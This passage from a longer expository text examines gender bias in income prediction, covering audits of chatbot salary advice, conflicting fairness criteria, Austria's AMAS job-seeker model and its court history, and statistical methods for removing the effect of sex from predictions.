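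Even a perfect forecast can be bad advice. In the running example, $18.17 an hour is the correct forecast for a woman outside care work, while men in the same job earn $20.09. If she asks for $18.17, she is unlikely to get more. Suppose she asks for $20.09 instead. The employer agrees with probability q and otherwise withdraws the offer, which leaves her with care work at $14.88. Asking for the higher figure pays off on average if

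q × 20.09 + (1 − q) × 14.88 > 18.17,

which is true when q is above about 0.63. If the employer would simply refuse and keep the offer at $18.17, she loses nothing by asking. The forecast can't tell her what q is, because it describes what women earn and not what happens when they ask for more.

The best case for advising women to ask for less is that employers may punish them for bargaining hard. Geiger and colleagues note that women often negotiate less aggressively because they face discrimination when they push harder. If so, q is lower for a woman than for a man, and a lower request could sometimes serve her better. A model would need evidence about employers' reactions to give that advice responsibly, and its answer should include the risk of such a reaction as the reason for the lower figure.

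A similar argument applies to flexible hours and parental leave, which women may value more on average. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group average to someone who has revealed nothing about her own preferences is statistical discrimination, even if the average is right. They also cite research finding that men's and women's preferences for family-friendly terms became more alike once the long-term cost in pay was clear. A chatbot could avoid guessing by asking what the user wants.

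### Whether instructions help

Telling a model to be fair is the simplest remedy, but little evidence shows that it works reliably. Gerszberg and colleagues added an instruction to evaluate all candidates fairly and without bias, and in other requests asked the model to explain its answer. The changes helped more often with pay than with hiring, but neither consistently reduced the differences between men and women. The 11-cent gap in Mistral's offers occurred with the fairness instruction in place. Asking for explanations also made the models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

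These results may understate how much instructions can reduce bias. The researchers scored bias as one minus the p-value, which measures how easily chance could explain a difference. With thousands of answers, even a small gap gets a score close to the maximum, so an instruction that halved the gap might barely change the score. The instruction also asked for fairness in general and didn't tell the models to ignore sex. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but Born and colleagues left remedies to future research.

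Removing explicit mentions of gender doesn't always equalize predicted salaries. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) masked these mentions in training data generated by a language model. GPT-4o-mini then predicted higher salaries in almost all cases, but a gap between male and female candidates remained.

Predictions can also be corrected outside the language model. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) does this for models that outsiders can't retrain. Using ACSIncome records, it asks the model whether a person earns more than $50,000 and, in a separate request, what the person's sex is, given an income above or below that amount. It then uses the answers to make the predictions fairer. This method suits yes-or-no predictions better than open-ended salary advice. Someone who wants advice can instead send the same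 request several times as a man and several times as a woman, with the chatbot's memory turned off, and compare the figures.

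## Fairness criteria applied to predicted income

An audit can measure how far a model's predictions for men and women differ, but someone must still judge whether the difference is unfair. Computer scientists have proposed many criteria for this, most of them variants of demographic parity, equalized odds or calibration within groups. Each addresses a different objection to an income model. When men's and women's actual incomes differ, a model that satisfies one criterion usually violates another.

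### What each criterion requires

Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution for women and men. With a cut-off, the model must place the same share of each above it:

P(predicted above | woman) = P(predicted above | man).

People who object to women getting lower estimates than men, whatever the explanation, are asking for demographic parity. This criterion doesn't depend on actual incomes, so a model can satisfy it by giving everyone the same estimate or by picking estimates at random.

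Equalized odds compares men and women whose actual incomes are the same. For a predicted amount, women who earn $40,000 must get the same distribution of estimates as men who earn $40,000. For a cut-off, the true positive rate and the false positive rate must both be equal:

P(predicted above | actually above, woman) = P(predicted above | actually above, man),

and likewise for people who are actually below. The complaint here is about mistakes, for example that the model overlooks high-earning women more often than high-earning men. A weaker version, called equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.

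Calibration within groups starts from the prediction. Among women with an estimate of v, the average income must be v, and the same must hold for men:

E[Y | estimate = v, woman] = E[Y | estimate = v, man] = v.

If the model gives probabilities, calibration requires them to be accurate for each sex. For example, among people given a 70% chance of exceeding the cut-off, 70% of the women and 70% of the men must actually exceed it. For yes-or-no predictions, the nearest equivalent is equal precision, meaning that the share of people predicted to be above the cut-off who really are is the same for women and men. Without calibration, the same estimate means different things for women and men. In the running example, the unaware model's estimate for people outside care work is too high for the women and too low for the men.

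Equalized odds and calibration both judge predictions against recorded income. If employers underpay women, a model that reproduces the underpayment perfectly will satisfy both criteria. Demographic parity avoids this problem by ignoring all differences in recorded income, including any fair ones.

### Why the criteria conflict

For predicted amounts, demographic parity and calibration conflict because the raw gap, 0.18 in the running example, must appear in either the estimates or the errors.

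| Model | Gap in average estimates | Gap in average errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on sex and occupation | 0.18 | 0 |
| Trained on occupation only | 0.097 | 0.083 |
| Sex-averaged | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Same estimate for everyone | 0 | 0.18 |

Demographic parity requires the first column to be zero, and calibration requires the second to be zero. The two columns add up to 0.18 in every row, so no model can satisfy both criteria.

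Calibration and equalized odds conflict whenever predictions are imperfect. For example, the interviewer forms the same impression of a woman's and a man's log pay, 2.90, but estimates 2.84 for her and 2.93 for him. Those estimates are calibrated because they are the best available given the impression and the person's sex. But if people whose true log pay is 2.90 make that impression on average, equally paid men and women get different estimates, which violates equalized odds.

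With a cut-off, four quantities are tied together. Let p be the share of a group whose incomes exceed the cut-off, TPR and FPR the true and false positive rates, and PPV the precision. In a group of N people, the model correctly places TPR × p × N above the cut-off. These are a fraction PPV of all the people it places there, so it places TPR × p × N × (1 − PPV) / PPV there by mistake. Dividing by the (1 − p) × N people who are really below the cut-off gives

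FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

In UCI Adult, about 31% of men and 11% of women have incomes above $50,000. Suppose a model has a precision of 0.75 and a true positive rate of 0.6 for both sexes.

| | 1,000 men | 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Actually above $50,000 | 310 | 110 |
| Correctly predicted above | 186 | 66 |
| All predicted above | 248 | 88 |
| Wrongly predicted above | 62 | 22 |
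| Actually below $50,000 | 690 | 890 |
| False positive rate | 9.0% | 2.5% |

Among people who earn less than the cut-off, men are more than three times as likely as women to be misclassified as high earners, although the model has the same precision and true positive rate for both sexes. A developer could set both false positive rates to 5% and keep both true positive rates at 60%, but precision would then be 84% for men and only 60% for women. A lender would therefore have good reason to trust a prediction of high income less when it concerned a woman.

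The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in 2017, in work prompted by the dispute over COMPAS risk scores. Journalists had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than White ones to have high scores. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. Both claims can be true of the same scores when the groups reoffend at different rates.

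Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for probabilities in 2016. Its core fits in a few lines. If a model is calibrated within a group, its probabilities for that group average p. Let a be the average probability it gives to people who are really above the cut-off, and b the average for those below. Then p × a + (1 − p) × b = p, which rearranges to

b = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − a).

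If the share of high earners differs between men and women, a calibrated model can give the same average predicted probability of high income to high earners of both sexes, and the same average to everyone else of both sexes, only if it predicts 1 for every high earner and 0 for everyone else. For example, suppose about 31% of men and 11% of women are high earners. If the average prediction for high earners is 0.6 for both sexes, the average for everyone else is 0.18 among men and 0.05 among women.

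Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds. Under equalized odds, the shares of men and women predicted to be above the cut-off differ by (0.31 − 0.11) × (TPR − FPR). This difference is zero only if the model is equally likely to predict a high income for high and low earners, which would make it useless. Combining demographic parity with equal precision can be impossible. If the model placed 20% of each sex above $50,000 with a precision of 0.75, then 15% of all women would have to be correctly identified high earners, but only 11% of women are high earners.

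Although these proofs show that the criteria can't all be satisfied exactly, developers can often reduce several gaps at once when a model exaggerates a difference between the groups.

### Parity within occupations

A common compromise is to require equal predictions only for men and women in the same occupation. The unaware model in the running example passes this test because everyone in an occupation gets the same estimate. The model that also uses sex fails it, because its predictions for men and women differ by 0.10 in each occupation.

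The case for this conditional parity is that overall parity would require a model that uses occupation to treat women and men in the same job differently. Sex-averaged predictions have a gap of 0.08 because more women do care work. To close it without ignoring occupation, the developer would have to estimate 0.08 more for a woman than for a man in the same job. A lender could fairly object to that, since lenders have no say in who becomes a care worker.

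The case against conditioning on occupation is that occupation is a mediator between sex and income. If employers turned women away from better-paid work, the resulting difference in predicted income counts as legitimate under conditional parity. The criterion also becomes easier to pass as job categories get finer. An employer could split care work into a better-paid title held mostly by men and a worse-paid one held mostly by women, and a model that gave each title its own estimate would still pass. If every title were held by only one sex, there would be nobody to compare and any model would pass. A model that fails with the 14 occupation groups in Adult could therefore pass with the more than 500 codes in ACSIncome.

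Conditional parity also doesn't limit how much the model deducts for an occupation. Suppose a model subtracted 0.50 for care work instead of the correct 0.20. Men and women in the same job would still get equal estimates, but the overall gap between men's and women's estimates would be 0.20, larger than the raw pay gap. An auditor who conditions on occupation needs to check that the deduction matches what the occupation pays. Even then, the argument for conditioning is much weaker for an employer auditing its own payroll than for a lender, because the employer decided who got which job.

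### Counterfactual and path-specific fairness

Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* that all the criteria so far are observational. They depend only on the joint distribution of features, sex, predictions and outcomes. The three firms with identical payroll files but different causes of the gap would therefore get identical results on every criterion. Causal criteria are meant to separate such cases.

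The best-known causal fairness criterion is counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person been of the other sex from the start. This is a much larger change than editing the sex entry, because everything that sex influences changes too. To apply the test, an analyst draws up a causal model, in this case one where sex affects both occupation and pay, and occupation also affects pay. The analyst then infers the person's other traits from the record, switches the sex, works out which occupation the person would have had, and runs the income model on the altered record.

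The unaware model estimates 2.725 for a woman in care work. Suppose people differ in how readily they go into care work, and the 60% of women and 20% of men who are readiest do so. As a man, she would then have had a one in three chance of being a care worker, and her expected estimate would be 2.886. If instead her occupation is unrelated to the one she would have had as a man, her chance of care work would be 20%, like any man's, and her expected estimate would be 2.918. The model fails the criterion by different amounts under the two assumptions, and the payroll data fit both equally well. This part of the causal model always rests on assumption, because nobody can observe the same person as a woman and as a man.

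The surest way to meet the criterion is to use only features that sex doesn't affect. The running example has no such features, so everyone gets the same estimate, 2.87. Real models would have to drop occupation, weekly hours, work experience and probably field of study.

Path-specific fairness removes only the influence of sex along paths that someone has judged unacceptable. In the running example, sex affects pay both directly (0.10) and through occupation (0.08).

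| Routes judged unacceptable | Gap allowed in the predictions |
|---|---|
| Direct only | 0.08 |
| Through occupation only | 0.10 |
| Both | 0 |
| Neither | 0.18 |

Most people would at first reject a direct effect of sex on predicted income, though some would accept it if it turned out to reflect unrecorded experience. The effect through occupation is harder to judge because the payroll file doesn't show why more women do care work. The method usefully requires people to state which influences they accept, but it doesn't help them choose.

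The assessment also depends on whether the analyst traces the routes from sex to pay or from sex to the prediction. The unaware model does not use sex as an input, so its entire 0.097 gap reaches the predictions through occupation. An analyst who accepts that route would approve the model, even though 0.017 of the gap comes from women's lower pay within each job.

### Moving the income cut-off

Results for the cut-off version of the task depend heavily on which cut-off the developer chooses. The unaware model in the running example estimates $15.26 for care workers and $19.43 for everyone else. With any cut-off between those amounts, it places 80% of men and 40% of women above the cut-off, but its errors change completely as the cut-off moves within that range.

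| Cut-off | Men actually above | Women actually above | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16 | 100% | 40% | Misses a fifth of the men above the cut-off |
| $17 | 80% | 40% | None |
| $19 | 80% | 0% | Wrongly places 40% of women above the cut-off |

With the threshold at $17, an auditor would report that the model satisfies equalized odds perfectly. Moving the threshold by a dollar or two produces an error that affects only men or only women.

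Ding and colleagues found the same sensitivity in real data when they moved the income cut-off in their reconstruction of Adult. The gap between men and women varied substantially, both in the share predicted to earn above the cut-off and in the true positive rate. They then tried to achieve demographic parity by setting separate thresholds for each group, by constraining training, and by altering the data before training.

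Enforcing either demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy significantly more when the cut-off was near $25,000, close to the median income, than when it was near $50,000. This is probably because few people earn above $50,000, so a model can bring the shares of men and women predicted to earn that much closer together by predicting it for fewer men, and still be right about most people. Much of the research on the Adult dataset has used the $50,000 cut-off, where less accuracy is lost.

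The trade-off between criteria also changed with the income cut-off. When Ding and colleagues constrained training to give demographic parity, the violation of equal opportunity grew steadily as the cut-off rose. At the highest cut-offs, so few people earned enough to be above the cut-off that the true positive rates were uncertain and the corrections were hard to compare.

In the newer census datasets, violations of the fairness criteria and the effects of corrections also varied greatly between American states. A model trained in one state and tested in another could become more or less fair, with no clear pattern. Violations were more stable over time than accuracy, and larger datasets did not necessarily reduce them. Anyone claiming that a correction works on income data therefore needs to specify the cut-off, the place and the training population.

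Developers also choose a second threshold, the predicted probability above which the model predicts "yes". Achterhold and colleagues varied this threshold in 2025 in a model of job seekers' chances of finding work. A correction for equalized odds had no effect at thresholds up to 0.3 but consistently reduced the differences between men and women at higher ones. This result is more encouraging than those for Adult, but it comes from a different test, in which the outcome itself stayed the same. Achterhold and colleagues also cite a study of a Flemish job-seeker model in which bias against minority groups depended strongly on the threshold.

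### AMAS, the Austrian job-seeker model

Achterhold and colleagues tested AMAS, a model that the Austrian public employment service (AMS) began developing in 2016. AMAS predicts re-employment, not income, but it is a rare government model with a published coefficient for sex. It estimates each job seeker's short-term chance of getting at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and their long-term chance of getting at least 180 days within two years. People with a short-term chance above 66% go into a high group, and those with a long-term chance below 25% go into a low group. Everyone else goes into a middle group, which was to get the most support.

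*Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) documents the model's method for the contractor that built it. Its example is a logistic regression for the short-term labour-market chance at the start of unemployment. A young Austrian man with only compulsory schooling, no health problems and a steady work record starts at 0.10 on the log-odds scale, or a 52% chance. Being a woman subtracts 0.14, which lowers the chance to 49%. Caring duties subtract another 0.15 for women, which lowers it to 45%, but they leave a man's chance at 52%.

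The service's chairman defended these numbers in AMS's *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), a letter to Austria's ombud for equal treatment. According to the letter, regressions had shown that caring duties affected re-employment among women but not among men. The service used 96 versions of the model for different records and lengths of unemployment. In some versions for the long-term unemployed, being a woman raised the score. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues report in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (2020) that the service defended the system more generally by saying it captures the "harsh reality" of the labour market.

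That argument relies on calibration. The published figures, which cover people with complete records at the start of unemployment, support it on a related measure.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Placed in the high group | 39% | 21% |
| Correct predictions in the high group | 80% | 80% |
| Placed in the low group | 3% | 5% |
| Correct predictions in the low group | 85% | 84% |

Precision is nearly equal, but demographic parity fails by a wide margin. The sex coefficient changes anyone's chance by at most 3.5 points, so it can't explain most of the 18-point difference in the high group. Other features probably matter more. In the example from Holl and colleagues, production work adds 0.17, and a spell of unemployment in at least three of the last four years adds 1.98, perhaps because it identifies seasonal workers whom employers regularly rehire.

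Critics saw a lower score for women as plain discrimination. In *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* (Kayser-Bril, 2019), Catherine Barnard, a specialist in discrimination law at Cambridge, said that the procedure probably violated the EU's main directive on equal treatment at work, and that caseworkers' freedom to overrule it would be no defence. The service replied that it was committed to spending half its resources on women and that few women were in the low group. According to the letter to the ombud, however, the minister had changed the spending target and the share might not stay at 50%.

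Allhutter and colleagues also raise an objection that comparing error rates cannot address. If the service gives less support to people it expects to stay unemployed, more of them will stay unemployed, and later versions of the model will be trained on those outcomes.

Whether the deduction hurts a woman depends on which threshold her score is near. A man with a short-term chance of 68% would be in the high group, while an otherwise identical woman would have a chance of 65% and be in the middle group, which gets more support. In the long-term model, a similar deduction would lower a woman's chance from 26% to 23%, below the 25% threshold, and move her into the low group. Accounts differ on how much she would lose there. Allhutter and colleagues describe less support and a transfer to an outside institution, while the AMS letter says that these institutions would see clients at least twice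 as intensively. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the low group had access to 90–95% of support measures but not to expensive specialised training.

### The ban and the court rulings

Data protection law stopped AMAS before any court had ruled on discrimination. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited its use from January 2021, when it was to become mandatory for advisers, unless the service had a suitable legal basis by then. According to the country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the authority reasoned that the law set out the service's tasks in general terms but didn't authorise this kind of profiling. The authority also feared that advisers might just adopt the computed score, which would amount to an automated decision of a kind restricted by the EU's General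 Data Protection Regulation.

A lower court annulled the ban in December 2020, and the highest court set that ruling aside three years later. On 1 September 2025 the lower court again ruled in favor of the employment service. It held that advisers always interviewed the job seeker first, could correct the score, and had real authority to decide.

Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the decision as supporting the continued use of AMAS, but according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the ban had forced the service to delete all the data and development work in autumn 2020. The article also reports that the service lost almost all of its investment of about €2.5 million and that its head said it would not revive the project. The dispute was about the legal basis for processing data and about who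 made the decisions. It did not settle whether a lower score for women was lawful.

### Which errors do harm

Achterhold and colleagues had to rebuild the model from published coefficients. They used the version for young adults and tested it on people under 25 who had registered as unemployed in Vienna in 2014. Their dataset has 678 people, and they kept 30% of them for testing. In this version, being a woman adds 0.20 to the score, while caring duties, again counted only for women, subtract 1.05.

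The model misclassified a third of the test group. Since about a third of these job seekers found enough work, predicting failure for everyone would have been about as accurate. About 39% of young women found enough work, compared with 30% of young men, but the model exaggerated this difference. The published differences and ratios imply that it placed about 21% of women and 2% of men in the high group.

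Job seekers placed in the high group would not have been a priority for support. Among people who did not find enough work, and so needed that support, the share wrongly placed in the high group was 19 percentage points higher for women than for men. The opposite error, supporting someone who would have found work anyway, was more common among men. It costs the employment service money but does the job seeker little harm.

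The evidence for this pattern is thin. The figures imply that the model assigned only about 20 members of the test group to the high group, around ten of them wrongly. The employment service had also told the ombud that it would keep everyone under 25 in the middle group whatever their score, because Austria guarantees them training. These women would therefore probably not have lost support. The 2014 outcomes also reflect whatever help caseworkers gave at the time.

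Setting separate thresholds for men and women nearly removed the differences in both error rates, but it raised the overall false positive rate from 7% to 11% and lowered precision from 50% to 38%. Errors became more equal partly because more people who needed support were classified as not needing it, which cannot be seen from the fairness measures alone.

In its letter the service declined to separate false positives from false negatives. It argued that the high group can contain only false positives and the low group only false negatives, and that the middle group involves no prediction. The distinction matters to job seekers because a false positive in the high group means they lose support. None of the standard criteria measures how much the support would have helped each person, which may matter most.

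Which errors do harm also depends on how an income model is used. The model that finds 60% of high earners of both sexes with a precision of 0.75 is an example. If a lender uses it to approve people with incomes above $50,000, the lender wrongly turns away 40% of qualified applicants of each sex. If a government uses the same predictions to reserve a childcare subsidy for people with incomes below $50,000, it wrongly refuses 9.0% of eligible men and 2.5% of eligible women.

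## Using sex in training to remove its effect from predictions

A developer who wants an income model's estimates not to depend on sex may need sex in the training data. The model in the running example deducts too much for care work when sex is left out, because the care-work coefficient then includes part of the women's penalty. Including sex lets the developer estimate the effects of sex and care work separately, then remove the effect of sex from the model's predictions.

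*Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the California Law Review, describes a consensus that blinding a model to race or sex won't prevent discriminatory effects. There is much less agreement about what to do with the attribute instead.

### Averaging over both sexes

To make sex-averaged predictions, the developer trains a model f(x, s) on the features x and sex s. For each new person, the model makes one estimate as if the person were a woman and another as if the person were a man. The developer averages the two with the same weights for everyone:

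h(x) = P(woman) × f(x, woman) + P(man) × f(x, man).

The prediction does not require the new person's sex. In the running example, the predicted log hourly wage is 0.5 × 2.7 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 2.75 for care workers, or $15.64 an hour, and 2.95 for everyone else, or $19.11. The difference of 0.20 equals the reduction in log wage for care work among people of the same sex.

An accurate unaware model computes nearly the same average, but it weights the woman's estimate by P(woman | x), which is 75% for care workers and gives them a prediction of 2.725. Using a weight that doesn't vary with a person's job is the only change, and it stops the job from standing in for sex.

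Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method of this kind for models that set prices or decide who is eligible for a programme. They tested it on data from an American system that profiles unemployed workers, much as AMAS did in Austria. Their method removes proxy effects but keeps more accuracy than a ban on every contentious feature. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, worked out the probability theory for insurers and describe Pope and Sydnor's procedure as essentially the same as theirs. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020) argues for statistical corrections with the same aim for race in the tools American courts use to predict reoffending.

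Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the formula with an invented health insurance portfolio in which women claim more often than men. Women are 85% of the smokers but 30% of the non-smokers. An insurer that ignores sex expects 0.229 claims per smoker, partly because most smokers are women. Averaging over sex lowers that to 0.200 and raises the figure for non-smokers from 0.176 to 0.184, so the remaining difference in price reflects only smoking.

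The weights can differ from the population's shares. In the insurance example, using the population's shares (44.8% women) gives expected claims of 110.77 against actual claims of 112, and raising women's weight to 48.3% closes the shortfall. The running example has no shortfall, because sex and occupation each shift log pay by a fixed amount. A developer could also put all the weight on men, so that everyone gets the estimate for a man with the same record. That raises every estimate by 0.05 and leaves the gap at 0.08.

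When a feature affects women and men differently, the weights also change the gap. In the earlier variant where care work costs women 0.30 and men 0.20, the gap in the averaged predictions is 0.08 with all the weight on men, 0.10 with equal weights and 0.12 with all the weight on women. Choosing the weights is the same choice as choosing the pay rates in the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, but here it affects people's estimates as well as how an analyst describes the gap.

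Like the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, the method needs overlap between women's and men's records. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a degree from a girls' college, which no man has. The analyst must drop that feature or assume that the difference between the sexes is the same for all colleges. The "Wife" value in UCI Adult causes the same problem, which the analyst can avoid by merging it with "Husband".

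### Four gaps from the same payroll

| Model | Gap in average estimates | Mean squared error | How it treats occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex as an input | 0.18 | 0 | Deducts 0.20 for care work, and 0.10 for being a woman |
| Sex dropped | 0.097 | 0.0021 | Deducts 0.242 for care work |
| Sex averaged out | 0.08 | 0.0025 | Deducts 0.20 for care work |
| Demographic parity | 0 | 0.0105 | Offsets the difference between women's and men's jobs |

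Using a model with sex as an input requires no position on why women and men hold different jobs, because the model only predicts pay as it appears in the payroll. Averaging out sex does require one, because it means accepting whatever part of the gap runs through occupation and removing the rest. Like parity within occupations, this is easier for a lender to defend than for an employer. Demographic parity means removing the 0.08 as well as the 0.10, on the grounds either that barriers caused the 0.08 or that its cause doesn't matter for the purpose.

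Dropping sex is the hardest of the four to justify on principle. It lowers a care worker's estimate because so many care workers are women, and few people would defend that if someone proposed it openly. But it has the smallest error on this payroll of the models that don't use sex at prediction time, though it only slightly outperforms the sex-averaged model.

Removing proxy effects and equalising groups are therefore different aims, a distinction that *What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) makes for insurance. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) presents a model in which the protected attribute adds nothing once the other features are known, so there is no proxy effect to remove, yet the model fails all three of the most common group-fairness criteria. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025)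 notes that the averaged and unaware predictions coincide when the attribute adds nothing in this way. This would happen at a firm that paid women and men equally in every job. Both models would predict the right pay for each job, but the gap of 0.08 would remain because the women and men would still have different jobs.

### Moving both sexes to a common distribution

A developer who wants demographic parity could just give everyone the same estimate. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, found the most accurate alternative for a model that knows each person's sex. For a woman, it works as follows:

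1. A model that uses sex estimates her pay.
2. The developer finds her rank among the women's estimates, for example the 30th percentile.
3. The developer looks up the estimate at the same rank among the men.
4. Her new estimate is the average of the two, weighted by the shares of women and men in the population.

The same steps apply to a man, with the sexes swapped. A woman and a man at the same rank within their own sex get the same estimate, so the two distributions become identical. This shared distribution, called the Wasserstein barycenter, requires the smallest average squared change in people's estimates of any distribution that both groups could share.

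| Rank within own sex | Women's estimate | Men's estimate | Common estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 20% | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.75 |
| Next 40% | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.85 |
| Top 40% | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.95 |

If one sex outnumbers the other, the common distribution is closer to that of the larger group. UCI Adult has about two men for every woman, so women's estimates would move about twice as far as men's.

In the running example, all 60 women in care work have the same record, so the method cannot rank them against each other. Chzhen and colleagues break such ties by adding a tiny random number to each estimate. The awkward result is that 20 of these women, chosen at random, get a prediction of $15.64 an hour, while the other 40 get $17.29. Without this random step, the only way to give women and men exactly the same distribution here would be to predict 2.87 for everyone. Ties are rarer in a model with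 many features, but they will occur wherever people's records match.

Once the first model exists, the correction needs records of features and sex, but not of pay. However good that model is, the correction is guaranteed to limit the difference between the shares of women and men with estimates below any given pay level. With about 10,000 people in the smaller group, the largest such difference is at most 6 percentage points on average.

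*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) restates the result that the error exact parity adds to the best model equals that model's unfairness, measured as the average squared change in estimates needed to bring the groups together. In this example, the added error is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.0105. Most of it comes from matching 40 women in care work with 40 men in other work, whose estimates start 0.30 apart.

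Developers can also remove only part of the gap between the sexes. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* compares two ways of doing so. The first moves everybody the same fraction of the way to the common distribution. Going halfway in the running example halves the gap to 0.09 but adds only a quarter of the error that going all the way would add, about 0.0026, because squared error grows slowly at first. The second maximises the number of people who get exactly the same treatment, so it merges estimates that are already close and leaves distant ones alone. In the example, 60 people of each sex would share estimates. The remaining 40 women, all in care work, would stay at 2.7, while the 40 men matched with them would stay at 3.0. The paper links the first approach to egalitarian views of fairness and the second to views that give most weight to getting enough people to an acceptable level.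 In this example, the second approach leaves behind the worst-paid group, which counts against it. In the paper's experiments, moving everyone partway also gave the better trade-off with accuracy, even on the measure that the second approach targets.

### Correction without knowing a person's sex

Chzhen and colleagues' method needs each person's sex at prediction time, which a lender or website may not have. Without it, parity increases the error more. If the model uses only occupation, any difference between its estimates for care work and other work will create a gap between women and men. The most accurate way to avoid that gap is to predict 2.87 for everyone, which gives an error of 0.0161 instead of 0.0105.

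The loss is usually smaller with more features, because the model can partly infer sex from them. The most accurate fair prediction in this setting depends on each person's ordinary income estimate and on how much more likely their features are for one sex than for the other. The finished model therefore has to estimate sex, even though sex isn't one of its inputs.

Guessing each person's sex and treating the guess as the truth may not remove the effect of actual sex from predictions. The example with part-timers showed that predictions independent of the guessed sex can still depend on actual sex. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* proves that a correction built for actual sex can also fail when it uses the guess instead. Suppose the employer applies the common distribution from the table above but guesses "woman" for every care worker and "man" for everyone else. Care workers then average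 2.817 and the others 2.90. More women do care work, so a gap of 0.033 between men and women returns.

The paper's own algorithm uses the probability of each sex instead of a yes-or-no guess. In tests on law students' grades and on crime rates in American communities, with race as the protected attribute, its results were close to those of methods that used race at prediction time. Its results on UCI Adult were similar. The shortcut kept more of the original gap, and on the crime data its trade-off between accuracy and fairness was worse than that of an existing method that also works without the attribute.

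### Ranking people by irrelevant traits

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that developers who want parity should use sex openly at prediction time. If developers withhold it, the model can only produce parity by favoring people whose other recorded traits are typical of women, and those traits may have nothing to do with the outcome.

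One demonstration uses simulated hiring records. Past employers hired only on experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. The records also include hair length, which played no part in hiring. A standard method that used sex only in training made men's and women's hiring rates almost equal by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience whom the old rule would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men whom the old rule would have rejected.

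The same thing can happen to estimated pay. Suppose 80% of the women and 20% of the men in each job of the running example have long hair. A developer could start from the sex-averaged model and equalise women's and men's average estimates by adding 0.067 for long hair and subtracting 0.067 for short hair. A short-haired woman outside care work would then get an estimate of $17.87, less than the $18.17 she earns. A long-haired man in the same job would get $20.42, more than the $20.09 he earns.

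The hair-length example is exaggerated, so Lipton and colleagues repeated the test on about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science. To simulate bias, they changed a quarter of the admitted women's records to rejections. The other features predicted gender only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59. Even so, the correction moved 43 applicants from admission to rejection, including five women, all of whom had records that resembled men's.

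They recommend using a separate threshold for each sex instead. Once the developer has decided what share of each sex to accept, accuracy is highest if the model accepts the people with the highest probabilities within each sex. Any other rule with the same shares would replace someone with a person of the same sex who has a lower probability. Separate thresholds therefore keep the order within each sex, and the developer can set them so that no woman loses a place. Chzhen and colleagues' correction for predicted amounts also keeps the order within each sex, apart from ties.

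Relevant features can produce the same distortion as irrelevant ones. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes an admissions model that reaches parity by favouring subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over machine learning. Such a model judges applicants on poor grounds and could encourage women to stay in fields where they are already well represented.

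A better reply is that the objection applies to forcing parity, not to using sex in training. Sex-averaged prediction also leaves sex out of the finished model, but it doesn't favor people with long hair. Among people of the same sex and job, hair length is unrelated to pay, so the trained model gives it no weight, and averaging doesn't change that. Averaging can still change how people rank when a relevant feature has a different effect on pay for women and men. If having children raised men's pay and lowered women's by the same amount, the averaged model would give no weight to having children, and mothers would move up relative to other women.

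Separate thresholds can treat a man and a woman with identical records differently, which some people regard as discrimination in itself. Lipton and colleagues accept that it may be discrimination in some settings, and that the legal status of the practice is disputed. Their proof also assumes that the developer knows the true probabilities, but a model trained on few women may estimate those probabilities badly.

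### Accuracy lost on income data

Lipton and colleagues also compared the two approaches on 32,561 records from UCI Adult. The uncorrected model was right for 85% of people. It placed 8% of women and 25% of men above $50,000, so the women's rate was 31% of the men's. The ratio in the actual records is 36%, so the model slightly exaggerated the difference.

The method that does not use sex at prediction time kept accuracy at 85% but made the ratio slightly worse, at 29%, even at its strongest setting. Separate thresholds for men and women raised the ratio to 53% at the same accuracy. A developer who can use people's sex at prediction time could therefore remove a good part of the disparity with almost no measured loss of accuracy. This is partly because the predictions closest to the threshold are nearly as likely to be wrong as right, so changing them has little effect on overall accuracy.

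The other method's failure on income data is weaker evidence about correction in general, because the method relies on an approximation, can't always reach parity, and gave widely varying results. On customer records, with marital status as the protected attribute, it raised the ratio from 49% to 84% and lowered accuracy by one point. On credit card defaults, with gender as the protected attribute, accuracy fell from 82% to 74% and the ratio got slightly worse.

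Reaching parity on income data reduces predictive performance more than these first steps do. The decision trees that Yakushev and colleagues tuned for equal shares lost a good deal of AUC without reaching parity. A small loss at Adult's $50,000 cut-off may not stay small near the median income, where Ding and colleagues found larger losses.

### Pay records that contain discrimination

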